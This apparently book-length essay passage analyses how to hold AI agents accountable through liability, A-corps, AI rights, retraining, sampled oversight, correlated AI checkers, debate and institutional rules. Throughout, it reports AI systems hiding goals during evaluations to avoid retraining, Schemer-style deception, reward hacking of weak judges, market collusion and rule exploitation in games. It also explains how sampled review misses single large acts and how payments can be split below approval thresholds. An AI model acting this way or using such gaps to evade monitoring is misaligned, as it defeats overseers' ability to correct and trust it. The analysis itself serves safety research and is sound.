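*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity friction" for the difficulty of changing identity, which people face and AI does not. It is hard for a person to change his fingerprints or replace everyone who knows him, but a sanctioned AI agent might clone itself and obtain new credentials. The directors of a failed firm may similarly set up a "phoenix company" to escape its debts.

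An AI agent that can start again under a new identity loses only the fine or the cost of starting again, whichever is less. If a court fines an AI trader 10,000 pounds and a new account costs 50, the trader can avoid the fine by paying 50. One solution is to raise the cost of a new account. Leibo and colleagues discuss registers in which each agent has a lasting identity and a deposit that it forfeits for misconduct. If every new identity requires a deposit of 10,000 pounds, the trader saves nothing by abandoning the old one. The drawback is that honest newcomers must pay the deposit too.

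Leibo and colleagues point to old precedents for both the deposit and the named defendant. A Roman slave owner could give a slave a fund called a *peculium* to trade with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. Similarly, an AI agent could have to hold capital or insurance against the damage it might do. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, because the ship is in the harbour and its owner may be hidden behind foreign shell companies. This remedy does not depend on remorse. Leibo and colleagues would like courts to have the same power over an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

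Another proposed approach relies on relationships more than on individual names. An agent could operate only if it had a recognised supervisor and place in an organisation, and when it did harm, its supervisor and peers would face milder penalties for failing to stop it. Shared penalties give colleagues a reason to watch each other, but also a reason to hide what they find. And if the colleagues are copies of one model, they may all make the same mistake.

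Either approach could use the developers of large models as gatekeepers, since they are few and easy to identify. But developers would not control every use, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights are public. Arbel and colleagues mention an open OpenAI model from which volunteers have removed most of the safeguards.

### A company run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity for AI agents, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. People would own it and have to disclose their ownership, but AI would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be a defendant in court.

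In the story of the slow internet, the assistant's A-corp would have a secret digital key, which its AI manager would use to issue limited passes. One copy could inspect the network settings but not change them, and another could spend up to $100. Banks and other firms would check each pass against a public register and refuse anything outside its limits. Even if the copy that approved the connection had vanished, the FBI could trace its pass to one A-corp and one owner. The contractor could then sue the A-corp, and the court would take the damages from its assets.

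The threat should matter to the AI even if it doesn't value money for its own sake or fear poverty, because pursuing any goal takes computing power, which costs money. This partly answers Kolt's point about fines. The threat would also make AI managers careful with their keys. If a manager gave full access to an AI with different goals, the A-corp's money might be spent on those goals or lost in court for the other AI's crimes. Careless A-corps would go bankrupt. Each of those that survived should behave like one agent with steady aims, and nobody would have to work out how many agents were inside.

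The incentives are weaker than they sound. The human owner could take all the money out as dividends and close the A-corp, leaving the AI with little to lose. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that an owner might prefer to let a profitable AI spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary, though the owner would then be paying for goals he doesn't share. The AI also may not care about the future. If its only goal is to finish today's job, it has little use for next year's computing power, so the threat of losing that power wouldn't be a deterrent. Bankruptcy would remove A-corps that courts caught doing harm, but not those that hid it well.

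Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the liability of an A-corp's owners to what they had invested, as with an ordinary company, though courts could hold owners personally liable if they gave the A-corp too little capital or used it to hide a fraud. They expect this limit to encourage people to register, but they don't think voluntary registration will be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials first. They think the law should eventually require AI agents that act in public to do so through A-corps. Even then, an A-corp with $10,000 could lose only $10,000, even if it did $10 million in damage. They list catastrophic one-off harms among the challenges to their scheme but don't answer that objection separately.

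### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), two of the same scholars, make a bolder argument for giving AI something to lose. They consider AI that is about as capable as people, can think strategically and has goals that people don't share. Its owner would want to switch it off or reprogram it. Because the AI already expects this, they think that threatening to punish it for misconduct adds little deterrence, as with a prisoner already due to hang.

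They model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to permanently disempower or destroy it. Each cell lists the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Whatever the humans do, the AIs do better by attacking. They get 1,000 rather than 0 if the humans attack, and 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the humans stay peaceful. The humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each side 3,000.

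Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might solve this, but only for some payoffs. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans then put the AIs to work instead of destroying them. The AIs get 1,500 if they obey, compared with 1,000 if they fight, and the humans get 3,500. But if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That leaves them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone, so no bargain of this kind works. The AIs also have good reason to doubt the promise, because every improvement in their treatment comes at the humans' expense.

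Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Trade benefits both sides. For example, people might supply computing power in return for a cancer cure. No court could enforce a peace treaty between humanity and AI, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But courts can enforce many small contracts, and each one gives both sides more to lose from a war.

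Suppose that peace also brings each side trade worth 300 a year, starting next year, and that each values a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain now. The trade is worth 2,700 in total, which raises the value of peace to 5,700, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Either side would still attack if it expected the other to, so with these numbers peace is possible but not certain. It also helps if each side can act as one, because a single company that broke its contracts with AIs, or one group of AIs that preferred war, could spoil the arrangement for everyone else.

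### Hume's weaker creatures

Trade restrains the AIs only while they need what people sell. David Hume described the general problem in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak to resist or retaliate. He thought that compassion would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice and the creatures could own no property. In his view, justice exists because it is useful to everyone who takes part, and the stronger side would gain nothing from it here.

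Salib and Goldstein accept that a very powerful AI might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them, and they confine their argument to AI of moderate power. But they expect that range to be wide because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, since any hour she spent typing would be an hour away from surgery. Similarly, AI that was better than people at everything might still benefit from buying their work.

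This shows that trade could remain profitable, but not that it would be more profitable than conquest. The surgeon's secretary is safe because the surgeon can't lawfully take his house. An AI strong enough to ignore the law might gain more by taking people's land and power stations than from anything they could make for it. The last-period problem would then apply to humanity as a whole, because people who foresaw such an AI would also have a reason to turn on it while they still could, and the AI would know this.

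Property rights might even bring the day closer, since an AI that trades successfully gets richer. Arbel and colleagues respond to a similar worry about A-corps by arguing that AI will produce great wealth in any case, and that governments can tax companies they can see. That is a fair answer as long as governments can collect the tax.

Beyond that point, people would depend on what Hume called humanity, which here means the AI's character. Hume's own example isn't encouraging. He remarked that Europeans in America had imagined they were in this position towards the people already living there, and had abandoned humanity along with justice. Unless people have limited the AI's power in advance, the economic case for checks therefore stops applying at the level of power where a mistake would be worst, and people have to rely on character, as the rival view holds.

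### Suing the people behind it

A court can avoid most of these puzzles by making people pay instead of the AI. A developer has money, expects to stay in business, and can change how its model behaves.

Arbel and colleagues object that holding only the developer liable would be like holding only Walmart liable when an employee commits murder. Walmart can't read the employee's mind or watch him all day, whereas he can prevent the murder simply by not committing it. But a developer seems to have more control over its AI than this comparison suggests. It can do something like running an employee through a thousand simulated shifts before hiring him and altering his motives afterwards, neither of which Walmart can do. Liability should therefore improve a developer's product more than it improves Walmart's staff.

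Deciding which company or person should pay is harder, because one company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third use it. Kolt suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. He warns against simply borrowing the rule that a principal's liability depends on how much control the principal has over the agent, because a company could then escape liability by controlling its AI less. A better model is the rule in American agency law that a principal is liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. But that rule covers only foreseeable harm, and much of what AI does is hard to foresee.

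Strict standards can also make AI less safe. Kolt notes that if courts held a specialised medical AI to a higher standard of care than a general one used for medicine, rich developers might avoid making specialised systems and leave them to poorer companies that would make them less safely.

Any such rule needs evidence about who did what. Kolt describes a proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues for identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, continuous tracking, and logs of what agents do. An AI's actions are easier to record than a surgeon's, because a developer can make the AI log them automatically, while a surgeon has to remember to write notes. Like a car's number plate, an identifier helps a victim find the owner, but it doesn't make anyone more careful, and somebody who means harm will remove it.

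The greatest difficulty is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion and its model has a small chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A $500 million precaution would reduce that chance by one percentage point. This reduction is worth $10 billion to society but only $100 million to the developer, because bankruptcy caps the developer's loss at $10 billion. A developer that cared only about money therefore wouldn't pay for the precaution. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof", and any company would be judgment-proof if it caused a large enough disaster.

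Compulsory insurance would raise the cap, but insurers can go bankrupt too. Salib and Goldstein cite a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil for strict liability and punitive damages. Punitive damages could help if courts imposed them for smaller accidents that might easily have been catastrophes, because the developer would then pay for the risk while it still had money. If no small accidents come first, only a rule that applies before the model is released can make the developer account for the risk.

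### Retraining is not punishment

When an AI does harm, its developer can change its dispositions directly, which no court can do with a surgeon. Leibo and colleagues count reform among the purposes of sanctions, alongside deterring others, removing a faulty agent and satisfying people's wish for justice. For AI, it helps to treat reform separately. A fine makes the offence less attractive without changing the offender's motives. In the clerk's inequality, it raises F, the penalty, and works only if the clerk thinks about it beforehand. Retraining aims to raise m, her reluctance to cheat, and would work even if she had never heard of it.

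Retraining an AI resumes its upbringing, which parents cannot do once their child is an adult. The closest human practices are rehabilitation and remedial training, which are slow, depend on the offender's cooperation, and improve one person at a time. A developer can correct one model and then install the new version wherever it runs the old one.

Retraining can also teach the wrong lesson. Arbel and colleagues compare training to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, which may teach it that the bedroom is fine. A model penalised for using a neighbour's network might learn to avoid networks, or to avoid only those whose owners complain. Retraining doesn't change copies that other people run from public weights. It also doesn't compensate anyone, so the defence contractor would still need somebody to sue.

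Correction may also act as punishment from the AI's side. An AI with a goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed, because it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. It would therefore have a reason to avoid retraining, and the easiest way might be to behave well whenever the developer was likely to be watching. The more thoroughly the developer corrects the problems it finds, the stronger the AI's reason to hide them. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models strategically concealed their goals during safety evaluations.

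Immunity helped to solve a similar problem with witnesses in Brereton's inquiry. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights is a step in the same direction, because it reduces what a model stands to lose when the developer replaces it. But such a promise works only if the model believes it. It would also have to leave the developer free to correct the faults the model revealed, and the model may want to avoid that correction.

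## Analysis of scale and speed: overseeing AI and limiting its power

Oversight and limited power can restrain an AI system that has nothing to lose, but societies designed both mechanisms for staff who work at human speed, can't copy themselves and have colleagues about as skilled as they are.

### Ten thousand actions an hour

Suppose that an AI agent pays bills for a large company. It takes 10,000 actions an hour, and its reviewers have time to read a random 60 of them, so each action has a 0.6% chance of review. If the agent repeats a fault 100 times, the chance that the reviewers see it at least once is

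1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

If it does something disastrous once, the chance is still 0.6%.

Random sampling works against petty theft because petty thieves have to steal many times to take much. If reviewers check 0.6% of payments, an agent that stole £10 with each payment would make about 167 payments, on average, before a reviewer saw one, and would take about £1,670. The same agent could send £1 million abroad in a single payment with a 99.4% chance of escaping review. Even if a reviewer did check that payment afterwards, the money might already be gone.

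These figures optimistically assume that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching the repeated fault drops from 45% to 26%. Rare checks can still deter people when the penalty is heavy, but under the clerk's inequality, a 0.6% chance of detection requires a penalty about 167 times the gain. It is hard to find any penalty that an AI agent would care about, let alone one that large.

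A sensible company would therefore choose which payments to review. If only 40 of the hourly payments exceed £1,000, it can hold those for approval and sample 20 of the rest. An agent trying to steal £1 million could avoid approval by splitting it into payments of £999, but it would need just over 1,000 of them, and the reviewers would have about an 87% chance of reading at least one.

Holding large payments for approval works because the amount of each payment is known. An AI agent's instruction to delete the only backup of a database can look like the thousands of routine instructions around it, and a company can't hold dangerous actions for approval unless it knows beforehand what makes them dangerous. Waiting for approval also removes some of the speed that made the agent worth having. A reviewer with 60 requests an hour has a minute for each, and may start approving them out of habit.

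Speed weakens limits on power too. A council that bars a clerk from signing any payment over £1,000 also relies, without saying so, on how few payments she can sign in a day. Under the same limit, an AI agent making 10,000 payments an hour could spend up to £10 million an hour. The council can fix this by also capping the hourly total. Other safeguards are harder to adjust. A tribunal that takes a month to correct an official's misreading of the law may be good enough if he makes 20 decisions a day, but an AI system could apply the same misreading to millions of people in that month.

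### When the checkers are copies

A company could use other AI systems to review all 10,000 actions. Suppose it uses two others, and each misses 1% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, both miss the same dangerous action 0.01% of the time, or one dangerous action in 10,000. If they are copies with the same blind spot, they fail together up to 1% of the time, and the second copy may add expense without catching anything the first missed.

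Models from different companies might be expected to have different blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence implies another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they provide roughly as much information as this many independent judges:

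k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main set of 1,000 questions, the correlation between the judges' errors (φ) was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel.

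People aren't fully independent either. Kohli put human judges at between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same measure, depending on the questions. Many of the sentences were also ambiguous enough to divide people, so some of the models' shared errors may only reflect a shared way of reading. But models also share errors on other tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice exam questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found that the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

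More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found this and warns that people will rely more on AI overseers just as those overseers come to share more blind spots. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, those less accurate than the first were overrated, because the mistakes they shared with it were marked as correct.

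All these studies measure honest mistakes, and two models that misread the same sentence won't necessarily both try to deceive anyone. But a checker that misses sabotage because it shares a blind spot with the model it checks is no more useful than one that covers the sabotage up.

Copying also changes the risk from the agents themselves. Suppose a government employs 1,000 officials, each with an independent 1% chance of being willing to join a plot. It then replaces them with 1,000 copies of a model, and there is a 1% chance that the model's training left a flaw that would make every copy join.

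| | 1,000 independent officials | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number who join | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody joins | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that 30 or more join | less than one in a million | 1% |
| Chance that all of them join | effectively zero | 1% |

A government that cared only about the average number of bad officials would see no difference between human officials and AI copies. For minor corruption it might even prefer the copies, since 99 times in 100 it would have no corrupt staff at all. But someone planning a coup that needs 300 accomplices would have practically no chance of finding them among the human officials and a 1% chance of finding them among the copies. The argument for designing rules around the worst case is therefore much stronger for copies than for people.

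Neither column is quite realistic. Officials join the same parties, and Australian soldiers learned bad habits from the same patrol commanders. According to an Anthropic statement that Willison (2024) quotes, every instance of Claude loads the same unchanging file, but a flaw that only certain requests trigger will affect only some copies.

Anthropic takes copying into account in its character training. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and to treat its reply as a policy for all of them. A surgeon's odd decision about one patient doesn't determine how the others are treated, but the constitution warns that Claude's errors can repeat across conversations, and gives this as a reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement.

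Limits on an AI model's power have to cover all its copies together. A £100 spending limit for each agent restricts very little if an agent can start 1,000 more. Similarly, the two-person rule for nuclear weapons would be nearly useless if copies of one model turned both keys.

### The child who hires a chief executive

The reviewers discussed so far were slow but could recognise a bad payment at least some of the time. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) imagines a much less capable overseer, an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no adult she can trust. She has to hire someone to run it without seeing CVs or asking for references. The applicants include Saints, who want to look after her interests; Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases her in the short term; and Schemers, who want the company's wealth for their own purposes.

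She could ask the applicants to explain their plans, but she can't tell a good plan from one that sounds good. If she hires whoever makes the decisions she would make, the company will run on an eight-year-old's judgement. A trial period doesn't solve the problem, because a Schemer can behave well until it ends. The child stands for people training a powerful model, and the hiring process stands for the training. Developers mostly reward behaviour that looks good to them, and any of the three types could produce it.

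But adults are often in a similar position. Few patients can judge a surgeon's technique, and few shareholders could run an oil company. They manage because they can consult rival experts, look at outcomes and rely on audits. Cotra denies the child most of this help. Without being any cleverer, the child would have a much better chance if she had the applicants' records, an accountant who answered to a court, and a second applicant who would get the job by proving that the first was cheating.

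Outcomes help only if they arrive in time and someone other than the agent reports them. Madoff's clients checked their returns, but his firm wrote the statements. Cotra describes an AI financial adviser that puts customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent, and she worries that models might tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to judge results. Outcomes also come too late when the first bad one is an irreversible disaster.

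Audits work best on tasks that are easier to check than to do. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, however brilliant its author. But an auditor who can follow every transaction in a 20-year investment strategy may still have no idea whether the strategy is wise.

Rival experts are probably the most important part of the reply. A patient knows far less than her surgeon, but she can ask another surgeon who understands everything he did. If AI became better at a job than every human, only another AI could check its work in this way. Cotra describes a disagreement about whether it would. Optimists think developers could reward models for reporting each other, so that even a Sycophant would expose a Schemer. Pessimists expect most of the powerful models to be Schemers, which don't care about human approval and would gain more by cooperating with each other once they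 were collectively stronger than people.

The disagreement resembles Olken's model of an office that can settle into being mostly honest or mostly corrupt. If the colleagues are copies of one AI model, or models given similar goals by similar training, the office is likely to be near one extreme from the start. The comparison with patients and shareholders therefore fails when every expert able to check the work has the same flaw or would profit from hiding it, and the harm would come before the results did.

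### Weaker judges and stronger models

Researchers have tested the idea of rival experts through debate, a procedure in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on scientific and technical subjects unfamiliar to most people. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. A single AI adviser, who argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, made no significant difference.

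People who read a debate were still far from reliable, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy to 65%. Weaker AI judges mostly didn't improve as much with debate, and some did worse. That is a problem for a company with 10,000 actions an hour to review, because it can't use human judges for all of them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps an AI judge. In their tests on programming and logic problems, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in three of the five pairings, and the critic helped in all three. In the other two, the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic to read, much as the Javanese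 villagers seemed to raise fewer problems when they expected an audit. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

A judge's weaknesses matter more when a model is trained to win its approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answers to mathematics questions. The model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. But in early trials the critic learned to exploit the judge, winning almost every case by writing at great length. Limiting its criticisms to 150 words solved this but also removed some useful explanation.

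The size of the capability gap also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. The paper estimates how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability if developers could use a chain of intermediate overseers, each checking a slightly stronger system. The success rate was 52% for debate, but only about 10% for finding sabotage in computer code and 9% for stopping a simulated escape. These rates fell further when the gap was wider.

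These estimates come from games between models, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The spread between games may be more useful than any one figure, because it suggests that the form of the task matters a lot. Developers should therefore try to structure work in ways that give the overseer an advantage.

Outside the laboratory there is usually no rival expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that users typically review one model's answer, and that many judges in earlier experiments went wrong because a lone human adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A user can ask a second model, but this is worth less than a second surgeon's opinion because models' errors are so correlated.

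### Many hands

A general who wants to seize power needs soldiers to occupy the capital and officials to carry out his orders, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, members of elite units in Moscow balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Refusal works only if enough people join in. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the army attacked under other commanders.

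Illegitimate power grabs have needed many people to cooperate, and in its constitution for Claude, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of those who might have refused. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

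Tom Davidson and colleagues examine the same danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry that leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves, or that someone could secretly build such loyalty into a model that many institutions later use. They also worry that a small group could gain sole access to the most powerful systems. Among other measures, they recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to the strongest ones.

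In Anthropic's passage, character is meant to substitute for a lost check. That check relied on an army containing many different people, enough of whom might object even if not every soldier was good. If copies of Claude replace the soldiers, the check depends on a single trained disposition.

Replacing human commanders with copies of one AI could be an improvement. If the training works, every copy refuses an illegitimate order, and a general can't turn to a more obedient commander. But if he finds a cover story that one copy believes, it will probably work on the others too.

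A copy may also fail to recognise what it is helping with. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* points out that separate instances don't share memory, and that many exist only briefly to do one small task, without knowing how it fits into a larger project. A copy that compiles a list of addresses may have no idea that the police will use it to arrest opposition politicians. A human clerk might not know at first either, but she could find out from the news or her colleagues. Anthropic lists limited context and the risk of deliberate deception as reasons for Claude to raise concerns or decline a task before doing anything more drastic. Declining may be enough to stop a coup, but the model has to realise that it is being asked to help with one.

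Whoever controls the training can also remove the refusal, or switch to a model that never had it. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, notes that the constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline models. Abiri adds that the company told TIME it wouldn't necessarily train the models it supplies to the US military on the same document, so the passage about a soldier's conscience may not apply to the models soldiers use. Abiri concludes that public institutions, rather than a company's principles, should determine how AI may be used.

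Public institutions are a better source of authority than a company, but they are also what a coup tries to capture. A law against misusing military AI offers little protection once the person breaking it controls the courts, and by then a refusal to follow orders may be the only check left. Governments could preserve the check that human refusal has long provided by reserving some jobs for human soldiers and officials, but they would worry about falling behind rivals that didn't.

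### Ways in which AI is easier to check

In other respects, AI is far easier to check than a surgeon or a soldier. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing systems before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Each stage is easier in some way with AI than with a person.

Before release, a developer can repeatedly test identical copies of an AI model. If the model gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar cases. No surgeon could perform the same operation 3,000 times with no memory of earlier attempts. The developer can also change one detail, such as whether a supervisor seems to be watching, and see whether the model behaves differently.

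Speed partly offsets this advantage. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 actions would probably not appear in 3,000 trials, but an agent that takes 10,000 actions an hour would produce it more than twice a day on average. The trials also have to resemble real use, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

While an AI agent is in use, automatic logs give a company better evidence than Australian commanders got from their patrols' own reports, because a log the agent can't alter doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. Logs also make sampling more powerful, because once a reviewer finds one bad payment, the company can search the whole record for others like it.

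A company can also give an agent access to one folder for ten minutes, or withdraw a permission from every copy of the agent at once. Unlike Ian Paterson's agreement to stop two procedures, a software permission doesn't depend on anyone keeping their word, as long as the agent can't bypass it.

Engineers can often restore deleted files from a backup or go back to an earlier version of the model, but they can't recall a leaked secret or revive a patient. A company could therefore let an agent work at full speed on tasks whose results can be undone, and require approval for the rest. That would save its reviewers' time for the single decisive acts that checking a sample of the agent's actions almost never catches.

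Researchers can also inspect part of what happens inside a model. For example, they can train a simple detector on its internal activity to flag signs of deception, but the detector may miss kinds of deception that weren't in its training examples. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind the AI Security Institute's summary, examines how auditing, monitoring and investigation could all become harder as AI advances.

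If methods for inspecting AI models improve, they could strengthen the case for relying on a model's character. Patients depend on checks partly because nobody can observe a surgeon's motives directly. Anthropic writes that trust in any system usually depends on insight into its intentions and abilities, through direct checks, a track record or both. A developer that could reliably read a model's motives could choose well-motivated models before giving them any power, which is much harder to do with surgeons.

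## Experiments with AI agents placed under institutional rules

Until developers can determine a model's motives, they can arrange its work so that those motives matter less, as societies do with strangers. Several groups have tried this with AI agents, mostly in small, artificial experiments. But researchers can rerun the same agents under different rules, which they cannot do with a human institution such as a hospital.

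### A writer, a fact-checker and a critic

*Artificial Organisations* (2026), by William Waites of the University of Southampton, describes a system in which AI agents divide the work of writing a document. The Composer drafts the text from a set of sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with those sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. A draft that passes goes to the Critic, which judges the argument without seeing the sources and scores it out of 100. If the score is below 85, the Composer tries again, using both agents' comments.

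Waites hides the sources from the Critic because a reader who knows that good evidence exists may not notice that the text fails to present it. Journals hide authors' names from reviewers for a similar reason, but a curious reviewer can often find out who they are. The Critic's software has no function for opening the sources. This limit on its power prevents it from breaking the rule, whatever its motives, without the need for a penalty.

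The system completed 327 of 474 projects (69%), most of them short documents or parts of documents. The Corroborator checked 733 drafts and classed 381 of them (52%) as fabricated, meaning at least one claim had no support. In the 98 projects with a full set of marks, the Critic's mark rose by about 25 points between the first draft and the last. A completed project cost 29 cents on average.

In one project, the Composer had to write a literature review, but its only source was a list of search results. It invented themes in its first draft, which the Corroborator rejected. The Critic gave 28 to a later draft that merely listed the results. The Composer then refused to invent anything and proposed four alternatives, which got 85. Nobody had instructed it to refuse, but the agents could read material about institutional design while they worked and may have picked up the idea there. Waites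 mentions an earlier refusal by an agent that had no such material.

The nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts is weak evidence of the quality control Waites sees in it, because a coin toss would also split them about evenly. To find out whether the verdicts are sound, people would have to check a sample of them, and Waites had no funding for expert panels. The rising marks are weak evidence too, since the system keeps revising until the Critic approves.

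The experiment also had no control group, such as a single agent doing all three jobs, so the results can't show that separating the roles made the documents more accurate. Every agent was a Claude 4.5 model, so they may have shared blind spots. People supervised the work throughout. Waites also had the system draft the paper about itself, which he discloses before the introduction.

### Written rules and enforced rules

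In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose adding penalties. They doubt that training can guarantee good values, because a model may learn a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

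Pierucci and colleagues propose a public rulebook that software can carry out. It sets out what each agent may do, what counts as evidence of a breach and what happens after one. Monitors apply the rules while the agents work, using rewards as well as sanctions, and keep a record for later review. The agents would still be trained in good values.

In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, the same group (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on collusion. They had AI models run two firms that sold the same two products. In each round, a firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could make more money by dividing the market, with each leaving one product to the other. They could see past sales and prices but couldn't send each other messages.

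Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested pairs of firms run by small models from OpenAI, xAI and Google under three conditions, with 90 runs of each. Some pairs used the same model and others used different ones. In the first condition, nothing discouraged collusion. In the second, each firm's instructions included a written constitution that banned it. In the third, a program checked for signs of market division and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort a suspension. Firms that went back to competing earned credits that reduced their fines. The program logged every step and sent both firms a notice each round. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

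| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made little difference to collusion, and two firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as matched pairs.

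Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to make the expected penalty at least as large as the profit from colluding, which is the clerk's inequality with conscience set to zero. The program imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or sanction, so most firms adjusted only after they had got into trouble rather than by working out the penalty in advance.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the program that punished collusion and the score that measured it both relied on how far each firm specialised and how concentrated sales were. A firm that learned to keep those numbers down would appear to have stopped colluding even if it had found another way to do it. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for some of that. Second, the notices told firms how to recover their good standing, whereas the constitution was a fixed text. No condition had the notices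 without the fines, so better reminders may explain part of the improvement.

### Games with costly punishment

In the collusion experiment, nobody had to give up anything to punish a firm. Among people, someone usually has to make the effort to punish, and everyone would prefer that someone else do it.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven AI agents played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. It received 20 tokens and could put any number into its group's fund, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. If all seven are in one group, a token put into the fund returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent who gave it. A selfish agent therefore gives nothing, although everyone does better if everyone gives. In the group with sanctions, a member could also spend one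 token to take three from another member, or to give another member one.

The table compares some of the models with people who had played a similar game in an earlier study.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
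| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The two o1 models, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, exploited the rules most. o1-mini usually joined the group without sanctions and gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. In one explanation, it wrote that giving nothing would maximise its payoff because there was no mechanism to enforce cooperation, which is how Hume's knave would have reasoned.

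The cooperative models are harder to interpret. Llama agents nearly always chose the group with sanctions but gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. They may have cooperated because they feared punishment, though it almost never came, or they might have cooperated without the threat. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence. The team tested models from early 2025, and o1-preview only once, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later work that also found that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation.

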